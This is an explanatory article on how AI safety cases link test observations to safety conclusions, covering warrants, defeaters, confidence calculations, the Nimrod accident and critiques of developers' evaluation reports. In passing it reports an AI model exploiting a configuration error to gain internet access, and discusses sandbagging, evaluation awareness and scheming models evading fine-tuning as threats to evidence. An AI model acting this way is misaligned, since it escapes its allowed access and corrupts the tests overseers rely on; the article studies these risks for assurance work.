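# Evidence and disclosure behind the conclusions of AI safety cases

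## What does a safety case conclude, and from what?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been adapting the idea to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in use. A safety case's conclusion can be as short as "the risk is very low", but it may rest on thousands of recorded test runs, some statistics and much expert judgement. Most of the people who rely on the conclusion will never see any of that material.

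A safety case concludes that a system is safe enough, not that it is harmless. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on the subject, takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable. The conclusion also depends on the setting. A developer might have a good case for a model that drafts code for engineers to review, but none for the same model running unattended on the open internet. For this reason, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument around the whole system.

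### Claims, evidence and warrants

A claim is a statement in a safety case that can be true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own". The top-level claim is the case's conclusion, and the writers usually split it into narrower claims that are easier to support. These claims ultimately rest on observations, which are what a person or program directly recorded, such as a transcript, a log entry, a score on one task or a survey answer. An observation becomes evidence when somebody offers it to support a claim. An evidence chain is the series of steps from observations to conclusion, each of which can be checked.

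*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common scheme of claims, arguments and evidence, in which the argument connects what the writer knows or assumes to the claim at issue. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1958) called the reason that justifies this connection a warrant, and the engineers who worked out the theory of safety cases in the 1990s drew on him.

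Warrants are easy to leave out because evidence and conclusion can seem to say the same thing. "The model cannot hack" follows from "the model failed all fifty hacking tasks" only if a model that could hack would have solved some of those tasks. This warrant is a separate claim about the tasks and needs its own support. It also has its own defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate the inference if they proved true. For example, the testers may have given the model no internet connection when every task needed one.

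Lee and colleagues define evidence as something that establishes facts which "lead directly to a claim", but on their own account of argument, nothing leads directly to a claim. The same problem arises in practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from safety engineering and law, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examined a template for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. They found that one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Lee and colleagues cite what appears to be the same template as an example of explicit argument. Diagrams and notations are meant to make such gaps visible, but drawing an arrow from evidence to a claim doesn't explain why the evidence supports it.

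### From reactors to language models

Feakins and colleagues record that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, though the practice dated back to the 1950s. The defence sector also adopted them, and Buhl and colleagues took their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. By 2021 the practice had spread widely enough that SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by a group of safety engineers, had separate entries for medicine, nuclear power, cars, rail and air. Safety cases suit regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its own design meets it, rather than regulation by a fixed list of rules for every operator to follow.

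In 2024, Buhl and colleagues, and separately Clymer and colleagues, proposed safety cases for frontier AI models. Both groups justified the proposal by pointing to the method's use in other industries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research agenda that same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks.

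On how well the method carries over to language models, Lee and colleagues stress the differences. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a precise specification, the same input gives the same output, and they can use known techniques to list the ways it might fail. Nobody specifies a language model's behaviour line by line. Its developer discovers what it can do after training, often has no agreed right answer to grade it against, and may later update it without telling the companies that have built products on it. So the evidence comes largely from testing the finished model.

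Feakins and colleagues accept that AI is new but think its safety cases have copied the wrong part of the safety-case tradition. The argument that an aircraft is fit to fly rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of it. AI safety cases have mostly argued that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour around the time of release and did not find it. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start at design and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise, they warn, it may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

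Finding no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe. A safety case that relies on it is only as good as the reason for thinking that the search would have found problems if they existed. Records of how a developer trained the model would help, though probably less than design records do in aviation, because they are a poor guide to everything the model can do.

In September 2026, OpenAI moved the safety case to an earlier stage, from release to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In these runs, a leading model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. As The Indian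 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* pointed out, the guidelines cover only this kind of training. They exclude deployment inside and outside the company.

The call came while OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The company stopped after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as something the company had already introduced.

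### The documents

Few conclusions about AI safety reach the public in a full safety case. Most appear in shorter documents with different writers and readers.

An evaluation report describes what testers did in one test or a group of related tests, what they recorded and how they interpret it. The developer's staff may write it for colleagues deciding what to do with the model, or an outside organisation may write it for the developer and the public. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced outside assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's plan in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo plans two reports that give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. One of the four claims Apollo will examine is that models have not attempted subversion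 (covertly working against their developer's intentions) during internal use.

A system card, also called a model card or model report, is a developer's public report on a model's testing and safeguards, usually published at release. It gathers many evaluations for readers such as customers, journalists and researchers. Its writers normally work for the developer. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson wrote the safety reports behind twelve OpenAI launches. On leaving, he said that AI firms are not "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's complaint is a reason to want system cards to state their reasoning, though it does not show that any of the twelve reports was wrong.

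In a risk report, a developer makes a case for how much risk its models pose, using evidence such as evaluations, security arrangements, monitoring and experience of use. Its readers include the company's leadership and outside reviewers, and regulators also have an interest in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of the models and risks it covers from a Californian law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act.

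A full safety case is the most demanding of these documents because it has to connect everything to one top-level claim about one system in one setting. Developers write it, and Lee and colleagues expect regulators to use it when approving a system and auditors to follow it across versions. OpenAI's plan also involves internal critics. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that a different member of the team looks for holes in the case and writes a dissent, which the training team answers. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the full list of guidelines was far better than existing practice but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

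The labels overlap in practice. A long risk report may come close to a safety case, and a system card may contain a short one. A more useful distinction is whether a document gives only results and a verdict or also explains how the results support the verdict.

### From a transcript to a release

An example shows how many of those reasons a conclusion needs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would let an amateur break into company networks. Its testers build forty practice networks, hide a file in each, and give the model five attempts to steal each file. They count a network as solved if the model succeeds at least once.

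| Level | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Transcript | On its third attempt at network 12, the model finds an outdated server, tries a known attack, gets an error message and gives up. |
| Score on a task | Network 12: no file in five attempts, so "not solved". |
| Result of an evaluation | The model solved 4 of 40 networks, or 10%. |
| Claim about capability | The model cannot get an amateur into a defended company network. |
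| Claim about risk | Releasing the model would add very little to the risk of serious cyberattacks. |
| Decision | Release the model to the public. |

Every line in this table could be true while the line below it is wrong.

If the error message on network 12 appeared because the model chose a bad attack, "not solved" is a fair score. If it appeared because the practice server had crashed, the transcript is still accurate, but the score reflects a fault in the test. The step from the scores to the 10% also needs a reason, because it depends on counting every run and on the rule for success. If the testers had required three successful attempts out of five, the same transcripts might have given one network in forty.

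Inferring the model's capability requires much more support. The practice networks must resemble defended company networks, and the safety case must explain why the model solved four of them (perhaps they had no defences). The inference also depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, attempts and training that bring out a model's best performance. If the testers stopped the model after thirty commands but a real attacker would let it run for a week, the capability claim may well be false even though the 10% figure is correct. Evaluation awareness could also undermine the inference, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

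Even if the capability claim is true, the risk claim does not follow, because amateurs are only one source of harm. Professional criminals, who can already break into networks, might use the model to attack ten companies in the time it used to take to attack one. No number of amateur trials would rule that out. The developer would need separate evidence about skilled users and about the safeguards that restrict their use of the model.

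The last step is a decision rather than a factual claim. Even perfect knowledge of the risk would not settle how much of it to accept, and for what benefit. Many developers try to settle part of this in advance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most such policies describe dangerous levels of capability and compare evaluation results with them to see whether a model has reached them. This makes the decision more predictable, but it combines several steps into one comparison. A reader who wants the reasons for believing that a given score means a given capability, and that this capability means unacceptable risk, has to look for them in the choice of threshold.

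People inside the company usually make the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) listed internal safety councils at Google DeepMind and a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, which reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

### Readers who have to rely on the conclusion

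Members of such a group can ask to see the transcript from network 12. A hospital choosing a model, a legislator or a journalist cannot. If the document gives them only the claim about risk, all they can do is decide whether to trust the developer. Showing the steps behind that claim would let them notice the limit of thirty commands and ask why an attacker would keep to it, even without seeing the transcripts.

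*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that opacity about testing and safety measures makes it hard to verify developers' claims and to establish who is liable when harm occurs. Developers can address this without publishing everything, which would be a bad remedy where dangerous capabilities are concerned. Under the terms Apollo has described, OpenAI may request that confidential information be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions, so that readers can still learn which step depended on the missing evidence.

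Written links also help the developer when someone finds a problem with the evidence. Suppose the testers in the invented example learn, a month after release, that thirty commands was far too few. The transcripts, the scores and the 10% are still accurate, but the capability claim needs new tests, and everything that depends on it is in doubt until someone runs them. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports them, require a plan for pausing all affected training runs at once when a newly discovered problem could invalidate the safety case. Staff can carry out such a plan only if they know what the case depends on.

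## How is a conclusion traced back to an observation?

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the end of each branch. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a common notation for this. A reader who doubts the conclusion can start at the top and check what supports each claim until they reach a record of something that happened.

### From something measured to something useful

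A tree like this can still hide weak reasoning, because the lower claims may only suggest the upper one. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter method of the same name, in which each step should be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper claim must be true as well. Its example is the claim that a software test process is sound, which rests on three others: the testers have a sound way of judging the outcomes, they follow a sound procedure, and they are testing the actual software. All three could be true and the process could still be unsound for another reason. The safety case's writers therefore add a side-claim that nothing else threatens the process, which they must support with separate evidence.

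A side-claim states the warrant for a step in the argument explicitly, so that critics can challenge it. If the writers can't close the gap between the lower claims and the upper one, Bloomfield and Rushby want them to keep the doubt visible by marking the step as inductive, meaning that the lower claims make the upper one likely but don't guarantee it. In an unfinished case, a placeholder side-claim that reads "something missing here" can mark the gap.

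Anybody can make a step deductive by adding the side-claim "if the test result is good, the system is safe". This moves the uncertainty into the side-claim, so the step is only as strong as the support for that claim.

The hardest step is usually the one from the evidence to the first claim about what it means. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish a measured claim (what the testers found) from a useful claim (what the finding means). Aviation engineers, for example, run a demanding test of whether each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. They use the measured claim that they ran this test and found no errors to support the useful claim that the program contains no unreachable code. An established theory of this kind of testing justifies the step from "something measured to something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby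 think that AI evaluation lacks such theories, and that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) therefore provide "very low confidence".

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One measure they use is the difference between the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false, divided by the sum of the two. For example, a model with no hacking ability might get a low score 95% of the time. If a capable model would also get a low score 90% of the time, because the testers gave it poor tools, the measure is 0.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.03, and a low score is almost no evidence that the model can't hack. If good tools would cut that 90% to 5%, the measure rises to 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and think that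 "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to expose useless evidence.

Defeaters can challenge any part of the tree. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to AI, sorts them by target. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report of the model breaking into a real network. An undermining defeater is a problem with the quality of the evidence, such as a fault in the scoring program. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is accurate, such as practice networks that were nothing like real ones.

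Under Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the claim it attacks and every claim above it unsupported. The writers can then refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk. The case is finished when they know of no credible doubt that would change the decision.

### One branch, from the risk to the score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contains a worked CAE tree for cyberattacks. The tree sets out an "inability" argument, which is an argument that the model could not do serious harm even if the developer removed every safeguard. One branch is shown below in slightly simplified wording.

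| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| C1.1 | Deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. |
| C2.1 | The model would not uplift attackers who use conventional cyberattacks. |
| C3.1 | It cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. |
| C4.1 | It cannot bring such a person up to a higher attacker's level on a set of practice tasks in finding weaknesses. |
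| C6.1 | It cannot do so in automated tests with a human overseer. |
| C7.1 | In that evaluation, it did not score higher than the baseline for a cybersecurity apprentice. |
| E7.1 | The evaluation result, with a secondary review. |

Uplifting an attacker means raising them to the level of a more capable type of attacker. The technical non-expert might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The numbering skips a level because the level 5 claims support the side-claim about the practice tasks.

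**C1.1 to C2.1.** Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Their warrant is that these two categories cover every attack that could make the risk unacceptable. They consider this logically true because the categories are opposites, and they offer no evidence for it. But they define a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and a novel attack as one that uses methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have described in print but no criminal has yet used fits neither definition. This gap is a defeater for the step, although rewording one definition would remove it.

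**C2.1 to C3.1.** Goemans and colleagues next list risk models, each a combination of attacker, method and target. Nobody can test every combination, so the developer tests at least the "easiest", meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. The warrant is that a model which can't enable an easy attack is unlikely to enable a worse one. This step is inductive because the worse attack is only unlikely, and Assurance 2.0 would require the writers to mark it as inductive. Goemans and colleagues themselves name one defeater, which is that governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list may omit them. Another is that the model's advice could be useless to a data analyst who can't follow it but valuable to a professional who can.

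Experience in aviation suggests that steps this high in the tree deserve the most suspicion. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that missed some hazards, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt with the failure of a single sensor. The equivalent mistake in an AI case would be to test thoroughly for the wrong risk.

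The step from C3.1 to C4.1 replaces a claim about attacks on power stations and hospitals with a claim about capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text in a target system. It assumes that a model that fails these exercises could not give the non-expert real help. For that to hold, the exercises must resemble or predict real attacks, and the pass mark must separate one level of attacker from the next. Goemans and colleagues would use experiments and expert estimates to support both conditions.

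They also list two defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, and adding up separate scores might miss what the skills achieve in combination. Another weakness is that the pass mark comes from the scores of real people. If the evaluators happen to recruit unusually able apprentices, the pass mark will be too high and a dangerous model could score below it. A pass mark that is too low errs on the side of caution. Readers therefore need to know who sat the test as well as what they scored.

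**C4.1 to C6.1.** The same tasks can be tested with the model working alone, working with hints from an overseer, or helping a human volunteer. The warrant is that the chosen set-ups cover the ways the attacker would use the model, and expert opinion supports this. A defeater would be an attacker who built an agent (a program that lets the model act by itself over many steps) unlike anything in the tests.

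**C6.1 to C7.1.** This step moves from what the model "cannot" do to what it "did not" do in tests. The warrant is that the testers drew out as much of the model's capability as this attacker could. Goemans and colleagues say this can fail if the testers don't try hard enough or if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. They want testers to keep improving the prompts and tools until further work yields little, and to train the model on examples of success. The defeaters they list include attackers who keep their best techniques secret, states with better training data than the evaluators have, and evaluation awareness. They thought sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024, but a developer would have to reassess this for each new model.

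**C7.1 to E7.1.** The last warrant is that the recorded result is correct and that the reviewers would have noticed a serious error. Barrett and colleagues treat C7.1 as following deductively from its evidence and suggest giving it a probability of 1. That is too high, because the grading program could have marked correct answers wrong. This is still the strongest step in the branch, mostly because C7.1 is such a narrow claim. If the model scored one point below the baseline and would have exceeded it on a second run, C7.1 would still be true, but C6.1 would be in doubt.

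Nearly all the risk of error therefore lies between C7.1 and C2.1, in side-claims about tasks, people and effort. A developer that published only E7.1 and C1.1 would disclose the two ends of the branch but leave out the side-claims, where errors are most likely.

### How doubt adds up

Every step on that branch adds some doubt. To see how much, Barrett and colleagues used a different part of the same template, the claim about novel attacks that Feakins and colleagues criticised for resting directly on evidence. Barrett and colleagues filled in some of the missing argument with invented details. In their version, the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Staff detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five and switch the model off within one more. A side-claim is that they complete these steps in sequence with no delay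 in between.

Seven components of this fragment need a probability: each of the three claims given its evidence, a side-claim for each claim (for example, that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown resembled a real emergency), and the side-claim about delays. The conclusion depends on all seven being true.

If the seven components are independent, so that the failure of one makes no other failure more or less likely, their probabilities multiply (the product method). With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Reaching 95% overall requires about 99.27% confidence in each, since 0.9927⁷ ≈ 0.95.

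The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances of failure instead. Seven doubts of 5% add up to 35%, so overall confidence is at least 65%. For 95% overall confidence, the seven doubts must total no more than 5%. If they are equal, each can be at most 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.7%, so the confidence in each part, p, must be at least about 0.9929. Under both methods, a modest target for a small fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in every part of it.

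Nobody is likely to be that confident about how executives would behave in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues' illustrative figures for the three claims were 60%, 90% and 80%. Even if all four side-claims were certain, the product would be only 43%. When they included some doubt about the side-claims, they got 20% by the product method and zero by the sum of doubts. A full safety case has many more components, and with fifty at 99.3% each, the product falls back to about 70%.

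Correlation changes these figures a great deal. The sum of doubts is a lower limit that holds however the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues write that the doubts add up exactly if they are independent, but what that requires is that no two of them can come true together. For seven components at 95% each, the possibilities are:

| How the seven doubts are related | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
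| No two can come true together | 65% |
| Independent | 70% |
| All come true together or not at all | 95% |

In the seven-day fragment, the detection, the update and the shutdown might all depend on the same team and budget, so a budget cut could ruin all three at once. If each component's chance of failing stays the same, failures that happen together leave more scenarios in which nothing fails. Within a single chain, multiplying the components' chances of success as if they were independent will therefore usually understate confidence when they share a cause of failure.

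Correlation has the opposite effect on separate arguments for the same claim. Suppose that a developer has two arguments that its model can't help attackers, one from automated tests and one from trials with volunteers, and each has a 90% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%, so there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound. Now suppose that half of each argument's 10% chance of failure comes from a shared weakness, such as the possibility that the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms in all of them. The chance that at least one argument is sound drops to about 95%, and adding more arguments with the same weakness can't raise it above that.

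Diverse evidence is valuable for this reason, but a developer has to show that it is diverse. Engineers have the same problem with backup components. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that a separately designed backup makes a system more reliable, but find it very hard to establish how much more, because "you cannot simply assume that failures are independent". Their later technical report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, proposes a method that treats claims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

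### Are the numbers worth having?

Many safety engineers doubt that confidence in a safety argument can be calculated reliably. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed proposed methods for doing so and showed that they could produce implausible results. The methods' inventors had usually illustrated them with an example whose answer looked reasonable, and had not tested them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help justify putting a critical system into service.

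Many practitioners share the doubt. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed such methods negatively and one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The supporter had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on each other, and had found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

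The product and the sum of doubts also give a lower figure to a careful case that spells out its assumptions than to a careless one that leaves them out, because every added claim brings some doubt with it. Bloomfield and Rushby let the writers adjust the result upwards to compensate, but the adjustment is itself a matter of opinion. A regulator that demanded a figure of 95% would therefore reward developers for hiding their warrants.

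Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect Graydon and Holloway's verdict to apply to Assurance 2.0. They calculate probabilities only after judging that the argument is sound, and they combine them conservatively. This answers part of the objection, since a method that starts from a sound argument is less likely to produce nonsense. But it doesn't meet the demand for validation, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the absolute figures have little significance. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probability as only one of four perspectives on a case, alongside its logic, the challenges to it and the residual risks.

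They recommend using the figures for comparison, either between two versions of an argument or to see where more work would help most. This is the best reason to produce the figures. The 60% for detecting attacks within a day is a guess, but writing it beside a 90% for another claim shows which claim worries the writer more and lets others ask why. Barrett and colleagues found reliable figures hard to get, but also found that the process of producing figures could improve the case.

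Another option is to count defeaters (doubts about the case) rather than estimate probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes scoring a case by how many of its identified defeaters have been resolved, such as "5 out of 8". This avoids having to make up a percentage, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one and leaves out any doubts that nobody identified.

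Barrett and colleagues tried to make the probabilities less subjective with a panel of language models. They based it on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. They used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if its estimates were close enough together.

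They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on these questions, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to how often the predicted events happened. They then asked the panel how likely each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold.

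| Defeater in the template | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better training data than the evaluators | 73% |
| Harm from novel attacks outpaces monitoring | 71% |
| Serious methods of attack stay secret | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have strong reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose convenient tasks | 66% |
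| Evaluators can't see the best techniques in use | 62% |
| A scheming model gets past fine-tuning | 19% |

If these figures were right and the defeaters were independent, the chance that no defeater held would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect a developer to deal with most of the defeaters when it builds a real case, so they don't conclude that the template is worthless.

The estimates are also weaker than they look. Ten repetitions of the whole process gave similar answers, with a spread of four to seven percentage points, but that shows only that the panel is consistent. Its members are fifty copies of one model, so they share the same training and the same blind spots even though they have different job titles. Seven of the eight estimates fall between 62% and 73%, so the panel hardly distinguishes between very different worries.

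Success on Metaculus also doesn't carry over easily to claims such as that evaluators "may bias tasks under pressure". Barrett and colleagues could check the Metaculus questions against definite answers, but nobody will ever settle this claim for evaluators in general, because it depends on the particular evaluators and what they did. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving the panel the evidence from the actual case and adding human experts. Both would help, although the mixed panel would need its own test on safety questions with known answers.

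### A chain on paper

A tree can look complete even when nobody has done the work behind it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, and its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had carried out the first two phases of the work for the Ministry of Defence.

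Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified" while giving its customer the impression that the job was complete. The safety case included the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, but its assessment of that hazard contained factual errors. Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years, which made writing the safety case a matter of paperwork.

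In Assurance 2.0 terms, an open hazard is a defeater that nobody has refuted. Each open hazard should have left the top-level claim unsupported until somebody dealt with it or knowingly accepted the risk. Instead, the people involved started from the conclusion and treated the steps as a formality. Thirty years of flying was some evidence of safety, but it couldn't show that a fuel leak beside a hot pipe was harmless.

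Feakins and colleagues think frontier AI developers could repeat this mistake, because their safety cases follow the form of the method but not its practice. They argue that developers can't appeal to the method's record in other industries, as the early proposals did, unless they adopt the techniques that produced that record.

These techniques are mostly routine management. Staff log every hazard and who has to deal with it. They try to remove each hazard, and if they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and signs for it. The safety case reports on all of this work.

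The branch from C1.1 to E7.1 falls short of this standard because it contains no fact about how the developer built the model. Goemans and colleagues openly limit the template to deployment decisions and present it as a proof of concept, and on the neighbouring branch they ask for monitoring and an emergency plan after release. This criticism will apply more strongly to any developer that fills in the template and calls the result a full safety case.

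Feakins and colleagues offer their own tree, which divides the control of each hazard into development, deployment and the period after release. But the evidence at the ends of its branches comes from published research on safety methods. The tree shows where a developer's records should go, but the developer would still have to supply them.

A longer process is no guarantee either. The Nimrod safety case came from the tradition that Feakins and colleagues want the AI field to learn from, and its writers had hazard categories, a customer with safety staff, and an independent adviser. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases because of their effect on how people think, and would rather have developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risk is what a safety case is for. That is true of a good safety case, but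 the Nimrod's writers produced theirs without gathering that evidence.

Haddon-Cave could at least use the log to count what they had left undone. Bloomfield and Rushby want writers to keep even refuted defeaters in the case, so that an evaluator with the same doubt can find the answer. A developer could publish a list of its defeaters, with the status of each, without revealing any dangerous transcripts. Readers would then know how many were still open when the developer decided to release the model.

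## What do AI evaluation reports disclose, and what do they leave out?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the dangerous-capability results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published for their latest models. He found that the companies reported plenty of scores but mostly did not explain why they thought those scores showed safety, or what result would have changed their minds. He also criticised the companies for getting weaker performance from their models in tests than users could, but he put the missing explanations first and thought they should be easy to supply.

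Two of his examples concern biological weapons. The companies have since replaced the models several times, but the examples still show what a missing warrant looks like.

OpenAI said in spring 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which implied that its new model, o3, could not yet do so. It reported o3's results on four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell strong models apart. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. Taken alone, these results suggest that o3 was dangerous. A model could pass a written exam on laboratory work and still fail to guide a beginner through it, but OpenAI did not give this or any other reason for its conclusion.

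Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Claude Opus 4, a stronger model that it said might have dangerous capabilities. It said Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern". Anthropic named thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly didn't explain what crossing one would mean or which tests its conclusion was based on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is weak reassurance if Opus 4 might be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic had dismissed one set of biology tests when it released an earlier model, saying they could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic said only that the new models were below the threshold on those tests.

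In both cases the company published its evaluation results and its conclusion, but not the steps between them. Readers therefore could not tell which results were critical evidence, meaning results that would have changed the conclusion if they had been different.

### A checklist for a single test

Two months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what a developer should publish about each test. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies in drafting it. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

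| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat that the test bears on; which results would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number of questions; their type and the scoring method; how the testers wrote and checked the marking criteria; for human markers, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for a marking program, which model it used, how it worked and whether anyone compared it with other markers |
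| Elicitation | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were active and how the testers allowed for them; the prompts, tools and other techniques |
| Performance | Typical or best scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | For a human baseline, who took the test, how they scored and how their test differed from the model's, and how the testers drew out their performance; without one, the reason and another point of comparison |
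| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and its connection to the evidence; what would have falsified it, and whether the developer wrote this down beforehand; forecasts of near-term performance; the time allowed for interpretation before release; notable disagreements |

The first group covers the warrant, the reasoning that links a test result to a conclusion about safety. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions on a virology test correctly. The developer would have to explain what an attacker needs that knowledge for and what score would have been alarming. A sample question would let an outside virologist see whether the test covers textbook facts or the practical know-how that a beginner lacks.

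The criteria on scoring and elicitation cover how answers became a score. If a language model marked the answers, readers need to know whether anybody checked its marking. They also need to know whether safeguards were on, because a model that refuses every question about viruses will score zero even if it could answer them correctly.

Readers need a baseline to interpret a score. "Above the human average" could mean better than undergraduates or better than specialists, and specialists who rushed through the test for a flat fee may have scored no better than undergraduates.

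The last group of questions covers how the results were used in the decision. The question about how long people had to interpret the results is a useful addition, because a company that receives them the day before launch has hardly any time to act on them. Answers to the question about disagreements would show readers whether the company's own experts found the conclusion obvious.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could earn full marks by thoroughly describing a useless test, but readers would then be able to see that it was useless.

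### Three reports against the checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies wrote their reports. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then all three settled the disagreements. They then invited each company to object.

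Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other. For example, a report can either include a human baseline or explain why there is none. As a result, only 23 criteria apply to a typical test. Between them, the companies met 16 of these at least in part, including eight in full. None met any of the other seven.

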